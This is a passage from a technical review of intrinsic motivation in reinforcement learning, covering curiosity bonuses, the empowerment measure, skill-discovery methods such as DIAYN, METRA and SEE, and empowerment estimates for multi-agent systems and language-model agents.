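There is much less evidence about network size. Mohamed and colleagues varied the amount of data but not network size, and Wang and colleagues' results on depth come from agents with goals. A larger predictor might explore better because it detects subtler novelty, or worse because its prediction error, which serves as the reward, runs out sooner. The rest of the agent certainly matters. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) attached several bonuses to the same strong agent and found that an older pseudo-count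 method matched newer ones on Montezuma's Revenge. Some of the progress credited to new forms of curiosity may therefore come from better underlying agents.

Since 2025, researchers have also added curiosity to language models, usually alongside another reward. *CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for surprising answers, meaning those to which it had assigned a low probability. A second signal measures disagreement among several critics. The first bonus rewards surprise at the model's own output instead of at the world, so the model can earn it by writing gibberish, which is a version of the noisy-television problem. *CDE* therefore caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward.

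*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) comes closer to reward-free training. It rewards consistency among the model's own answers and adds a bonus for unlikely reasoning steps. The bonus is meant to keep the model's attempts varied, so that it doesn't settle on one answer as the majority-vote models did. This method also guards against noise, with a penalty that stops a few extremely unlikely words from dominating the reward.

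Curiosity can also work without being a reward. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), an agent that operates phone apps looks up outside information when it is uncertain about an app it hasn't used before.

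## Empowerment and skills

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choices can affect what it later observes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as something an agent or animal could pursue when it has no more specific goal. They compare it to mobility in the board game Othello, where a player should, other things being equal, prefer positions with more available moves. A curiosity-driven agent has no reason to stay in a room once it can predict everything that happens there, but an agent that seeks empowerment may still do best to stay, because its choices can affect what it observes even when the results are familiar.

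### Empowerment on a grid

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing n actions and receives it by reading its own sensors n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce:

E(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(a₁, …, aₙ ; state after n steps | start in s)

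If an agent has a hundred actions that all have the same visible result, its empowerment is 0. If nothing in the world is random, empowerment is log₂ of the number of reachable states, because the agent can choose its actions so that every reachable state is equally likely.

In an empty grid of 5 by 5 cells, an agent can move in four directions or stay put. It has 25 possible sequences of two actions, but many end in the same cell. The agent can end in 13 different cells if it starts at the centre, but only 6 if it starts in a corner.

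| Steps | Cells reachable from the centre | Empowerment | Cells reachable from a corner | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 4 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 15 | 3.91 bits |
| 8 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 25 | 4.64 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment over a horizon of two steps goes to the centre of a grid, where it can reach the most cells. If the horizon is eight steps and the agent can reach every cell from every other, empowerment is the same everywhere and gives it no reason to move. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". To avoid it, somebody has to choose a horizon short enough that the number of reachable cells depends on where the agent is.

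Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors, which someone has to choose. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in an infinite grid and calculated five-step empowerment, which was 5.93 bits with no box nearby. It rose to as much as 7.79 bits near a box the agent could push, because the agent could choose the box's final position as well as its own. It fell slightly, to 5.86 bits, near a box that wouldn't move. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere.

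Randomness makes the calculation harder. Suppose an agent has two buttons. One does nothing, and the other opens a door half the time. If the agent presses each button equally often, the state of the door carries 0.311 bits of information about which one it pressed. The maximum is 0.322 bits, which the agent reaches by pressing the unreliable button 40% of the time. For larger problems, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best proportions, but it requires the probability of each outcome after each sequence of actions. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

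### Potential and effective empowerment

Capacity describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining that we remove the agent's controller and study only its body. Most skill-learning methods instead measure how much a particular set of behaviours affects the future.

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, define both quantities for policies that take a code z as an extra input. Each value of z selects one skill. The agent receives a code in its starting state s₀, keeps it for the whole attempt and ends up in a future state s₊, drawn from the discounted occupancy measure. The two definitions are

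effective empowerment: E_eff(π, s₀) = I(z ; s₊ | s₀)

potential empowerment: E_pot(s₀) = max over π of E_eff(π, s₀)

Effective empowerment is a property of a set of skills, while potential empowerment is a property of a state. Suppose an agent in the centre of the 5 by 5 grid has four skills, one for each corner, and uses them equally often. Over four steps, its effective empowerment is 2 bits, because the corner it ends in identifies which of the four codes it had. Its potential empowerment over the same horizon is 4.64 bits. A policy that ignores its code has an effective empowerment of 0 from any state.

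Agents that maximise potential empowerment also behave differently from those that maximise effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues give the example of a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the top and stays there, because from there it could go down in any direction. A set of skills that maximises effective empowerment goes down the hill, taking a different route for each code.

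Their definition also lets the agent choose among skills, which are policies that can react to what happens, whereas Klyubin and colleagues had it commit to a whole sequence of actions in advance. In the example of the television whose button switches to a random channel, an agent that commits in advance has at most 1 bit of control over the picture, because it can only decide whether to press the button. An agent that reacts can keep pressing until the channel it wants appears, which gives it 3 bits of control if there are eight channels and enough time.

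Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, found that letting agents react to what they observe made a large difference, although Salge and colleagues had expected little difference in most scenarios. The agents trained in grids where the environment pushed them in a random direction after each step. Some saw where they were throughout, and others saw only the starting and final states. The table shows roughly how many states each kind of agent could reliably reach.

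| Grid | Steps | Fixed sequences | Policies that react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 6 by 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open, 10 by 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 15 by 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

Calculating empowerment from fixed action sequences, rather than letting the agent react to what it observes, can reverse which places look attractive. Gregor and colleagues built a grid with a narrow, safe corridor and an open square where half the cells allowed only horizontal moves and the other half only vertical ones. A wrong move sent the agent to a trap, and moves sometimes failed, so an agent that didn't look soon lost track of which kind of cell it was on. Empowerment calculated from fixed sequences was highest in the corridor, but agents that could react crossed the square safely and could reach far more places there.

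### Learning skills from a code

Blahut–Arimoto is no use for a robot with a camera. Gregor and colleagues' method, usually called VIC, gets around this by training a classifier to guess the agent's code from where it ends up. One round goes as follows:

1. The agent draws a code z from a distribution p(z | s₀).
2. It follows the policy for that code until it reaches a final state s_f.
3. The classifier q looks at s₀ and s_f and gives a probability for each code.
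4. The agent receives the reward r = log q(z | s₀, s_f) − log p(z | s₀).
5. Training improves the classifier's guess and makes the policy more likely to earn the reward.

With four equally likely codes, the reward is 2 bits if the classifier gives the right code a probability of 100%, 0 bits if it gives 25% (chance), and −4.6 bits if it gives 1%. For any classifier, the average reward is at most the mutual information between code and final state, and is therefore a conservative estimate of effective empowerment.

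The distribution of codes matters when some skills are duplicates. Suppose code 1 leads to one place while codes 2 and 3 both lead to another. Drawing all three equally often gives 0.92 bits of mutual information between code and destination. Drawing code 1 half the time gives 1 bit, the most that two destinations allow.

Unlike many curiosity rewards, this reward doesn't grow with randomness the agent can't influence. In one of Gregor and colleagues' experiments, the agent saw two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either one, and the program then picked a random image of the new digit. There were 3.6 billion possible pairs of images but only 100 pairs of digits, and a version of the method reached an empowerment equivalent to 99.5 states. In another grid, the agent first learned to go to different places and only later to push blocks around, and it ended with about 1,200 distinguishable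 outcomes.

The version with explicit codes was hard to train with neural networks, and with continuous codes only some runs succeeded. It also discouraged exploration. When the agent reaches a new place, the classifier has no training data from there and will probably predict the wrong code, so the agent gets a low reward. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) describes the same problem. Curiosity rewards have the opposite effect, because a network's errors about a new place increase the reward for going there. Gregor and colleagues' second version, which used the actions themselves in place of codes, explored better. But *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that its reward is biased in random environments and can lead the agent to settle on a worse set of skills.

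Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, made the approach more practical. Their method, DIAYN, differs from VIC in three ways:

- As *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) explains, the classifier has to recognise the code from every state along the way, where VIC looked only at the final one. A VIC skill can wander anywhere as long as it ends somewhere distinctive, while a DIAYN skill should get to its own territory quickly and stay there.
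- The policy earns a bonus for acting randomly. *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (2019) gives the reward for a step as log q(z | s) − log π(a | s, z). The bonus discourages skills that differ only in their movements and not in where these lead.
- The agent draws from a fixed list of codes with equal probability, so it no longer has to learn how often to use each one.

DIAYN learned to make simulated robots walk and jump. In several standard tasks, one of its skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward.

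Fixing the probabilities slightly reduces the number of bits an agent gets. With the two buttons above and two equally likely codes, it gets 0.311 of the 0.322 bits available. Ji and colleagues prove that drawing the code from a continuous range removes this loss. The policy can then assign 40% of the range to the unreliable button.

A more serious problem is that a robot can earn the maximum reward without moving much. With 50 codes, the reward can't exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, and the robot can reach that limit by holding 50 slightly different poses, as long as the classifier can tell them apart. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) also notes that methods of this generation learned only small sets of skills.

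METRA, a method from 2024, deals with this by rewarding movement in a learned space. A network turns each state into a vector φ(s), the code z is a direction in the same space, and the reward for a step is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Training keeps the vectors of neighbouring states at most 1 apart, so distance in this space reflects how many steps a journey takes. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the total displacement in the direction z. A robot that wriggles on the spot therefore earns about 0, while one that keeps going for 200 steps can earn up to 200, so the skills spread out.

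Contrastive successor features (CSF), published in 2025, keep METRA's reward but replace the constraint on neighbouring states with a contrastive classifier much like the one used for goal-reaching. The classifier is given a single step and must pick out the code that produced it from among randomly drawn codes. The agent also learns to predict how φ will change over the rest of the episode, and multiplying this prediction by a code gives the value of an action for that skill. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji et al.) describes both methods as approximately maximising the mutual information between the code and one step of movement, so METRA belongs to the same family although it looks different.

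None of these methods directs the agent towards states with high potential empowerment. The agent usually starts in the same place each time, and its skills spread out from there. The methods do provide a lower bound on the potential empowerment of the starting state, because the best possible skills must carry at least as much information as the skills the agent has. Ji and colleagues use such a bound as the reward for a separate policy. The bound can be far too low in places where the agent has hardly practised.

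### Potential empowerment as a radius

Earlier work had found that empowered states tend to be central. In Klyubin and colleagues' 10 by 10 maze, for instance, cells with higher ten-step empowerment mostly had a shorter average walking distance to the other cells. *The Geometry of Empowerment* gives a precise sense in which empowered states are central, without using walking distances.

Let P(s₀) be the set of all occupancy measures that an agent starting in s₀ could produce. Ji and colleagues prove that

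E_pot(s₀) = min over q of [ max over p in P(s₀) of KL(p ‖ q) ]

One can read potential empowerment as a game between an agent and an observer. The observer makes a single forecast q of where the agent will end up, without knowing which behaviour it will choose. The agent then picks the behaviour that the forecast fits worst. Potential empowerment is the misfit, in bits, when the observer has made the best possible forecast. If the agent can leave a room by either of two exits, a 50–50 forecast has a misfit of 1 bit whichever exit it takes. A 70–30 forecast has a misfit of 1.74 bits if the agent takes the less likely exit, so 50–50 is best and potential empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent ends up at the exit it didn't choose one time in ten, the best forecast is still 50–50, but the misfit drops to 0.53 bits.

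The best forecast is the centre of the set P(s₀), and the misfit is the set's radius. In an optimal set of skills, every skill lies at this distance from the centre and at a corner of P(s₀). An optimal set of skills can therefore include "always go left" but not a compromise such as "go left most of the time".

A small experiment shows how this kind of centrality differs from spatial centrality. In a 5 by 5 grid with walls, the agent could enter some cells only if it was carrying a key. A policy trained to maximise potential empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle of the grid. Without the key, the agent can reach fewer cells from the middle.

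This leaves open how empowerment relates to walking distance. The theorem shows that an empowered state has a large range of reachable occupancies, which is close to the definition of empowerment. It doesn't show that such a state has the shortest average route to everywhere else, and Salge and colleagues mention a case where it need not. A pushable box beyond the agent's horizon has no effect on the agent's empowerment, however many possibilities the box would add later.

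Ji and colleagues also connect empowerment with bottlenecks, such as a door between two rooms. Suppose an agent makes repeated attempts from s₀, each ending at a random time, until one ends in a particular state. They prove that potential empowerment measures how much the agent reduces the number of attempts, on average and on a logarithmic scale, by using the right skill every time instead of drawing a new one for each attempt. With four skills that reliably lead to four different places, a random choice takes four attempts on average and the right skill takes one, a reduction of log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

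The formula holds for every state, bottleneck or not, so the evidence about doorways comes from the experiments. In an 8 by 8 grid divided by a wall with one opening, potential empowerment with γ = 0.5 was high both at the opening and in the middle of each side. With γ = 0.95 it was highest around the opening. This makes sense because going left or right from the opening decides which room the agent will be in for a long time.

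### What empowerment guarantees about later tasks

The practical case for empowerment is that an agent with many options should cope well with whatever task it receives next. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for worlds with finitely many states. The agent first learns its skills without a reward. Somebody then draws a reward r at random, and the agent uses whichever of its skills earns the most. The average result is

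J(s₀) = E over r of [ max over z of E( r(s₊) | s₀, z ) ]

Each state's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/b(s), where b is a reference distribution over states. If b is uniform, the variance equals the number of states. This keeps the results the same if somebody splits each state into two identical halves. The theorem is then

J(s₀) ≥ I(z ; s₊ | s₀) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

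The information is measured in nats, so the agent is guaranteed an average reward of about half its effective empowerment. With the best possible skills, this guarantee is about half the state's potential empowerment.

The proof compares one skill with the average of all the skills. Under a random reward, the skill is better than the average half the time, so an agent that can choose between them gains in those cases and loses nothing in the others. The gains grow with the difference between the skill's occupancy and the average occupancy. A set of skills can carry a lot of information only if their occupancies differ, so a lot of information implies large gains.

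For an agent with two reliable exits, the lower bound on J is 0.34 and the true value is 0.80. With 100 reliable exits, the lower bound is 2.3 and the true value is about 25. The bound is therefore very loose when an agent has many skills, and Ji and colleagues' own experiments show the same trend.

#### More empowerment, less reward

A lower bound doesn't determine which of two states is better. Ji and colleagues give an example in which the less empowered state has the higher J. From the first state, two skills lead with certainty to two different end states. From the second, three skills each reach their own end state with probability 23/30 and each of the other two end states with probability 7/60. Potential empowerment is 1 bit for the first state and 0.57 bits for the second, but J is 0.80 for the first and 0.95 for the second.

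Part of this gap arises because the variance of the rewards equals the number of end states, so the agent with three end states has larger rewards available. If both starting states belonged to the same world, with the same spread of rewards, the more empowered one would do slightly better. The conclusion still holds, though, if the three skills are a little more reliable. The table gives J in units of the rewards' standard deviation.

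| Starting state | Potential empowerment | J |
|---|---|---|
| Two end states, each skill always succeeds | 1 bit | 0.564 |
| Three end states, each skill succeeds 77% of the time | 0.57 bits | 0.550 |
| Three end states, each skill succeeds 80% of the time | 0.66 bits | 0.592 |

Empowerment heavily penalises unreliable skills because they make it hard to infer from the outcome which skill the agent used. An agent seeking reward can often tolerate some unreliability if it can reach more places as a result.

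#### Many skills in a very small space

In continuous spaces, empowerment can have no connection to how much skills differ in reward. Suppose a robot can place its fingertip at any of 1,024 points inside a ball with a radius of 1 centimetre. If it gets there in one step and stays, and γ is 0.99, its empowerment is 0.99 × log₂ 1,024 = 9.9 bits. If the reward changes by at most 1 for each metre of distance, no two skills can differ in reward by more than about 0.02. With infinitely many points in the same ball, empowerment is infinite, but the differences in reward are still at most about 0.02.

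Salge and colleagues had already pointed out that empowerment can be infinite in a continuous world without noise, and that real machines always have some noise. Noise makes empowerment finite, but it doesn't make the skills more useful. A robot with a more precise arm still has higher empowerment because it can choose among more points in the same small ball. The theorem for finite worlds avoids this difficulty by giving each state a reward unrelated to those of other states, so two neighbouring cells can differ in value as much as two distant ones. DIAYN's nearly identical poses show the same problem in practice. METRA's use of distance looks like a step towards solving it, although Ji and colleagues prove no adaptation guarantee for METRA.

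#### Control over things that do not matter

The theorem also assumes that no state is more likely than another to matter. If rewards vary more in some directions than in others, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation in the least variable direction. It disappears if some difference between states never affects the reward.

For example, an agent in an entrance hall with 1,024 doors, each leading to a different room, has about 10 bits of empowerment. If the reward is random but the same in every room, being able to choose a room is worth nothing, and J is 0. Ji and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any number of skills, even if the total variance of the rewards is fixed.

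### The AI Empowerment Hypothesis

Salge and colleagues proposed in 2013 that empowerment gives an AI system a motivation that doesn't depend on its task, and that the resulting behaviour is "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". They offered this as a hypothesis to investigate. It seems to rest on four premises:

1. One can define empowerment without knowing the task.
2. An agent that maximises empowerment goes where it can bring about many different futures.
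3. Being able to bring about many different futures helps with a wide range of tasks.
4. The tasks that people care about fall within that range.

The formula for empowerment contains no task, but someone has to choose the horizon, the sensors and, in a continuous world, the noise. These choices determine which states score highest. When Ji and colleagues restricted empowerment in Crafter to the agent's inventory, they used their knowledge of what matters in the game. Such a restriction specifies less than a reward function would, but it can include much of the same information.

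Whether maximising empowerment leads an agent to states with many possible futures depends on how well the agent can measure empowerment. In a small grid with known dynamics, it does so almost by definition. An agent that estimates empowerment from its own skills goes where it already knows how to do many things, and may avoid a place where it could do more after some practice. Gregor and colleagues argue that an agent should aim for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, which is much harder to estimate.

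The premise that having many possible futures helps with many tasks has the best support and the clearest counterexamples. It holds on average, as a lower bound, for independent rewards in a finite world, but fails for some smooth rewards and some uneven ones. It also has a little experimental support. In a 15 by 15 grid with four rooms, Gregor and colleagues' agent learned to collect a new reward much faster if it had first practised controlling its surroundings. However, the grid was small and had one reward location, and nearly everything the agent could control was relevant to the task.

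I find the last premise the weakest.

People's tasks are not independent draws for every state. They usually concern a few variables, such as whether the cup is on the table, and they ignore most of what a robot could control, such as the exact angle of its elbow. In the 5 by 5 grid, if the goal is equally likely to be in any cell, an agent waiting in the centre needs 2.4 steps on average to reach it, and one waiting in a corner needs 4. If the goal is nearly always in that corner, the corner is the better place to wait, and nothing in the calculation of empowerment could reveal this. (Theorems about power-seeking ask a related question about agents that already have a reward.)

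Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a desired state if that state has low empowerment. Such states are common, because finishing a task often means giving up options. An agent told to park in a narrow charging bay, for example, would have fewer places to go once inside. At best, then, an agent can use empowerment to choose where to wait for a task, but it needs another objective once it is given the task.

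## Agents trained to maximise their own empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment in 2005, but for two decades researchers could maximise it only in small worlds and for simple machines such as pendulums, because it requires one maximisation inside another. To find out how much control a state offers, an agent has to search for the behaviours whose results from that state are easiest to tell apart. This gives the reward for only that state, and the agent needs the rewards for all the states it might visit before it can work out where to go.

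In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) state that calculating empowerment exactly takes roughly Nᴷ × S² operations for N actions, K steps and S states. With 5 actions, 5 steps and a room of 20 by 20 cells, that is 500 million operations, which a computer can manage easily. Adding a single box that the agent can push multiplies the number of states by about 400 and raises the number of operations to about 80 trillion. Over 100 steps, the same 5 actions can form about 10⁷⁰ sequences.

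### VIM and LatentGCE

Mohamed and Rezende's method, VIM, replaces the exact calculation of empowerment with neural networks. One network generates sequences of actions, and another predicts which actions led from one state to a later one. These predictions give a lower bound on empowerment, much as VIC's predictions of skill codes do. A further output learns to predict empowerment directly from the state.

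In rooms with at most 400 states, VIM's estimates of empowerment from small images closely matched the exact values. In another test, lava flowed through a maze, and the agent built a wall to keep it out while looking only five steps ahead.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, took a different approach with LatentGCE. It learns a representation in which the outcome is a matrix times the action sequence, plus noise. The capacity of such a channel has a known formula:

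E(s) = max of ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + σᵢ pᵢ), with Σᵢ pᵢ ≤ P

Here σᵢ is how strongly the agent's actions affect the outcome in direction i, pᵢ is the effort it puts into that direction, and P is the total effort available. If P is 1 and the two strengths are 4 and 1, the best split of effort is 0.875 and 0.125, which gives 1.17 bits. A simple search finds the split, so the inner maximisation takes little computation.

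Agents given this estimate as their only reward learned to swing a pendulum up and balance it, and to keep a one-legged robot standing. When balancing a pole on a cart, agents trained with LatentGCE did about as well as agents rewarded for keeping the pole upright. Empowerment suits such tasks because a small push can make an upright pole fall either way, and people also want the pole upright.

Both methods measure how much control the agent has when it fixes its action sequence in advance, so they underrate states where it needs to react to what happens. LatentGCE also needs data on a wide range of action sequences from the most empowered states, and such data are hard to collect in a large world.

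### Using skills to measure control

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues use the lower bound that learned skills give on a state's potential empowerment. Their method, SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), trains two policies together. The skill policy receives a code and carries out the matching skill. The other, which I will call the positioning policy, moves the agent to places where its skills have the most distinct effects. Training repeats these steps:

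1. The positioning policy acts for the first 100 steps of an episode.
2. The program draws a random skill code z, and the skill policy follows it for the rest of the episode. This phase lasts 300 steps for the robots and up to 900 in the survival game.
3. A classifier learns to identify the code from an earlier state s₀ and a later state s₊.
4. The skill policy learns to reach states that make its code easy to identify.
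5. To estimate a state's empowerment, the algorithm draws eight codes and averages the rewards it expects those skills to earn from there.
6. The positioning policy receives this estimate as its reward.

The classifier's score for a code is

f = z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)) / 0.1

where φ is a learned representation, as in METRA. Suppose there are only four codes, pointing right, left, up and down, and the skill for "right" moves φ by 0.3 to the right. The scores are 3, −3, 0 and 0. The classifier then gives the correct code a probability of 91%, and the skill earns 1.86 bits. If a wall limits the movement to 0.03, the probability is 33% and the skill earns only 0.40 bits. States near the wall therefore have a lower average, and the positioning policy learns to avoid them.

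The reward in bits compares the correct code's score with the scores of other codes. This comparison discourages exploration, so SEE leaves it out for the first 30% of training and phases it in over the next 50%. Until the comparison is fully phased in, the rewards do not properly estimate empowerment.

Switching policies within an episode lets the agent practise its skills in the places the positioning policy found. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes, the agent still learned skills from its usual starting point, but the positioning policy no longer reliably found the middle of an arena or the blocks it was supposed to control.

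### An ant, a ball and three cubes

Ji and colleagues tested SEE on three simulated robot tasks, in which they chose the variables that counted towards empowerment.

| Task | Variables that count | Where the agent positions itself | What its skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 numbers in the state | Middle of the arena | Walk off in different directions |
| AntSoccer | Position of the ball | Next to the ball | Kick and dribble the ball in different directions |
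| BuilderBench | Positions of three cubes | Behind the cubes | Knock the cubes in different directions |

The experiments used five seeds for SEE and LatentGCE and three for VIM. SEE found these positions consistently. In Ant, agents trained with the two older methods, VIM and LatentGCE, barely moved. In AntSoccer, the VIM agents mostly stayed put, while the LatentGCE agents sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where an agent should have less control over it. In BuilderBench, agents trained with either older method disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them.

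The researchers wrote their own versions of the older methods because VIM has no public code and LatentGCE's is incomplete. These versions reproduced the earlier pendulum results, including VIM's failure to find the upright position, so coding errors are probably not the main reason for the poor results.

The two ant tasks show that the designer's choice of variables affects what the agent does. When empowerment includes the ant's own position and joints, the ant can have plenty of control without touching the ball, and it goes to the middle of the arena. When empowerment includes only the ball, the ant goes to the ball, though it also starts much closer to it in that version. Choosing the ball as the thing to control therefore did part of what a reward would normally do.

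### Seven or eight achievements

Ji and colleagues also tested SEE in the survival game Craftax-Classic, where the agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and chooses among 17 actions. The game records 22 achievements, which SEE doesn't use in training. When only the inventory counted towards empowerment, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode. The researchers trained agents with five random seeds and tested each in 128 random worlds.

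The best earlier method without a task reward, Mohamed and colleagues' curiosity method C-TeC, unlocked about 5.5 achievements. For comparison, *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) lists all but four achievements in Crafter, the original game, as solvable by an ordinary reward-trained agent. The four are collecting a diamond, defeating a zombie, making an iron pickaxe and making an iron sword.

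SEE's lead over C-TeC is less clear than it looks from the numbers, partly because the methods used different underlying learning algorithms. Ji and colleagues report a billion steps of training, but their list of settings gives two billion, plus 0.9 uncounted steps for each of those. If the settings are right, a full run used about 3.8 billion simulator steps. The uncounted steps come from copying the game at the moment of the switch and trying new skills in the copies, and a physical robot could not copy its world this way.

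The achievement count also covers the whole episode, but the positioning policy controls only the first 100 steps. Much of the score may therefore reflect how varied the skills are, as well as how good the agent is at finding empowered states. The test didn't include VIM or LatentGCE, so it doesn't show how they would have compared.

### Tools, shelter and staying alive

In one episode, the positioning policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills made a pickaxe, collected stone, built a furnace, planted a tree, slept and defeated an enemy. Gathering materials makes sense for an agent trained to control its inventory, because with enough wood and a table it can keep the wood or turn it into a sword or a pickaxe.

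The agent also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Death ends its control over the inventory, so survival is useful even though health doesn't count towards empowerment. Ji and colleagues report that an agent rewarded only for staying alive learned survival skills but no complex crafting, although they give no figures for this comparison.

Rewarding an agent for empowerment should lead to different behaviour from rewarding it for staying alive. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, and an agent has 2 bits of control per step without wood and 3 bits with it. If it stays alive indefinitely, its total empowerment reward is 40 without wood and 60 with it. An agent that gets 1 for every step alive totals 20 with or without wood, so it has no reason to gather wood unless wood helps it survive. Either agent loses about 60% of its total if it dies after ten steps.

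Early in training, an agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables. Ji and colleagues describe such shelters as a defence against the enemies that appear at night. The main examples of shelter and survival each come from a single seed. Selected images from the other four seeds show agents placing objects, but they don't show how often agents built shelters or whether the shelters helped.

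A simpler explanation is that building changes the inventory. Placing a table uses up wood and planting a sapling uses up the sapling, so a skill might include both actions even if there were no zombies to keep out. Removing the enemies and counting how often agents still built enclosures would help to separate the explanations. Also, if "early" means the first 30% of training, the agent built its house before its rewards properly estimated empowerment.

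### High information without meaningful behaviour

Ji and colleagues found in theory that an agent in a continuous space can have high empowerment even when its choices make little difference. A practical version of this problem appeared in the experiments with SEE.

One variant of SEE replaced the classifier's simple comparison of φ(s₊) and φ(s₀) with a more flexible network. In Ant, this variant gave higher empowerment estimates than standard SEE, but the agent covered less ground. In AntSoccer, the ball reached 280 cells of the arena, compared with 539 for standard SEE, and the trained skills barely moved it. The classifier had become good at recognising small differences, so training did little to encourage skills that produced large ones.

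Another variant followed the definition of empowerment more closely by treating a state as a starting state only if a skill actually began there. In Ant, its classifier overfitted to tiny changes, and its positioning policy hardly moved. Standard SEE avoids this in the robot tasks by treating many states along each trajectory as starting states.

SEE also adds random noise to the robots' states when it trains the classifier. In the ant tasks, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a skill has to change the state by more than roughly that amount for the classifier to recognise it reliably.

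Craftax-Classic showed the opposite mismatch. Using many starting points along each trajectory produced high achievement counts, but the empowerment estimates collapsed. The variant with the most achievements, more than nine, used a reward that never compared the correct code with the others, so its values did not estimate empowerment by the end of training. Learning varied skills clearly helps in this game, but the evidence that maximising empowerment itself helps is weaker than in the robot tasks, where the agents visibly move to places that offer more control.

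### Estimating empowerment from recordings

SEE has to act to find out what it can control. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates potential empowerment from recorded behaviour alone. The usual methods compare an outcome with the skill the agent was trying to carry out, but a recording doesn't identify that skill.

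Garg and colleagues instead imagine 50 skills and learn the occupancy measure that each would produce. They do this one recorded step at a time:

occupancy of s₊ from s = (1 − γ, if s₊ is s) + γ × occupancy of s₊ from the next state

The method then adjusts the skills to make their occupancies easier to tell apart, while penalising departures from the recorded actions. It also adds noise to the actions, so that paths running side by side overlap and count as less distinct.

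The resulting maps look sensible. Empowerment was high around a football and at the two junctions of a maze, and low in the maze's dead ends. It dropped sharply at teleporters that sent the agent somewhere random. None of four older methods, adapted to recorded data, produced a comparable map. Nobody can calculate the true values in these continuous worlds, so the researchers had to judge the maps by eye.

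In a recording of a robot arm moving a block, the estimate of the arm's empowerment rose as the gripper took hold of the block, fell while the arm carried it through the air, and rose again as the arm put it down. The arm had fewer options while carrying the block because it had to keep its gripper closed. An agent that only maximised this estimate might therefore avoid carrying things.

Garg and colleagues used empowerment to help contrastive agents explore, without rewarding them for staying in one place. Their bonus depends on the highest empowerment anywhere along a trajectory, so an agent loses none of the bonus by leaving a state of high empowerment. With five seeds, the bonus helped in five of nine combinations of task and dataset and made little difference in the other four.

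### When other agents want control too

One agent's actions can make the future less predictable for another. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026), each agent treats the effects of other agents' actions as noise. A simple channel with signal strength 3 and noise strength 1 has a capacity of ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit. If another agent adds noise of strength 2, the capacity falls to 0.5 bits.

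Shah and colleagues calculated empowerment from the known dynamics of their simulations, without training any networks. They first linked two pendulums with an elastic tendon and had each maximise control over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it tended to hold itself upright and restrain the other. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright together. If the stronger pendulum instead maximised its partner's empowerment, the partner needed much less strength to reach the upright position.

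They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tended to align with their neighbours. Under the usual rules, the agents all ended up moving in nearly the same direction, and each lost much of its ability to choose a different one. When the agents maximised control over their own headings, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In another simulation, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader. These agents aligned with one another, and the leader moved in the opposite direction.

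These results show that agents with the same objective can block or support one another, depending on their strength and on whose empowerment they maximise. The results come from small physical models with known equations, so it is unclear whether learned agents in a richer world would behave similarly.

### Language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures empowerment in language models without training them to increase it. Its method, EELMA, uses two contrastive scores to predict a later observation, one given the agent's action and one without it. A step contributes 1 bit if knowing the action doubles the probability of the later observation. The average over many steps is an estimate of effective empowerment.

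A capable agent that always did the same thing in a given situation would score 0 on this measure, since its action would add no information. The researchers therefore collected behaviour from agents pursuing many different goals. In two text games where they could calculate the true values, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

Song and colleagues then tested older models, including GPT-4o and o3, on simulated websites. In three of four domains, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with task reward. The shopping domain showed no clear relationship, perhaps because reasoning about prices was harder than navigating the site. When they pooled the website results, the correlation was only 0.39.

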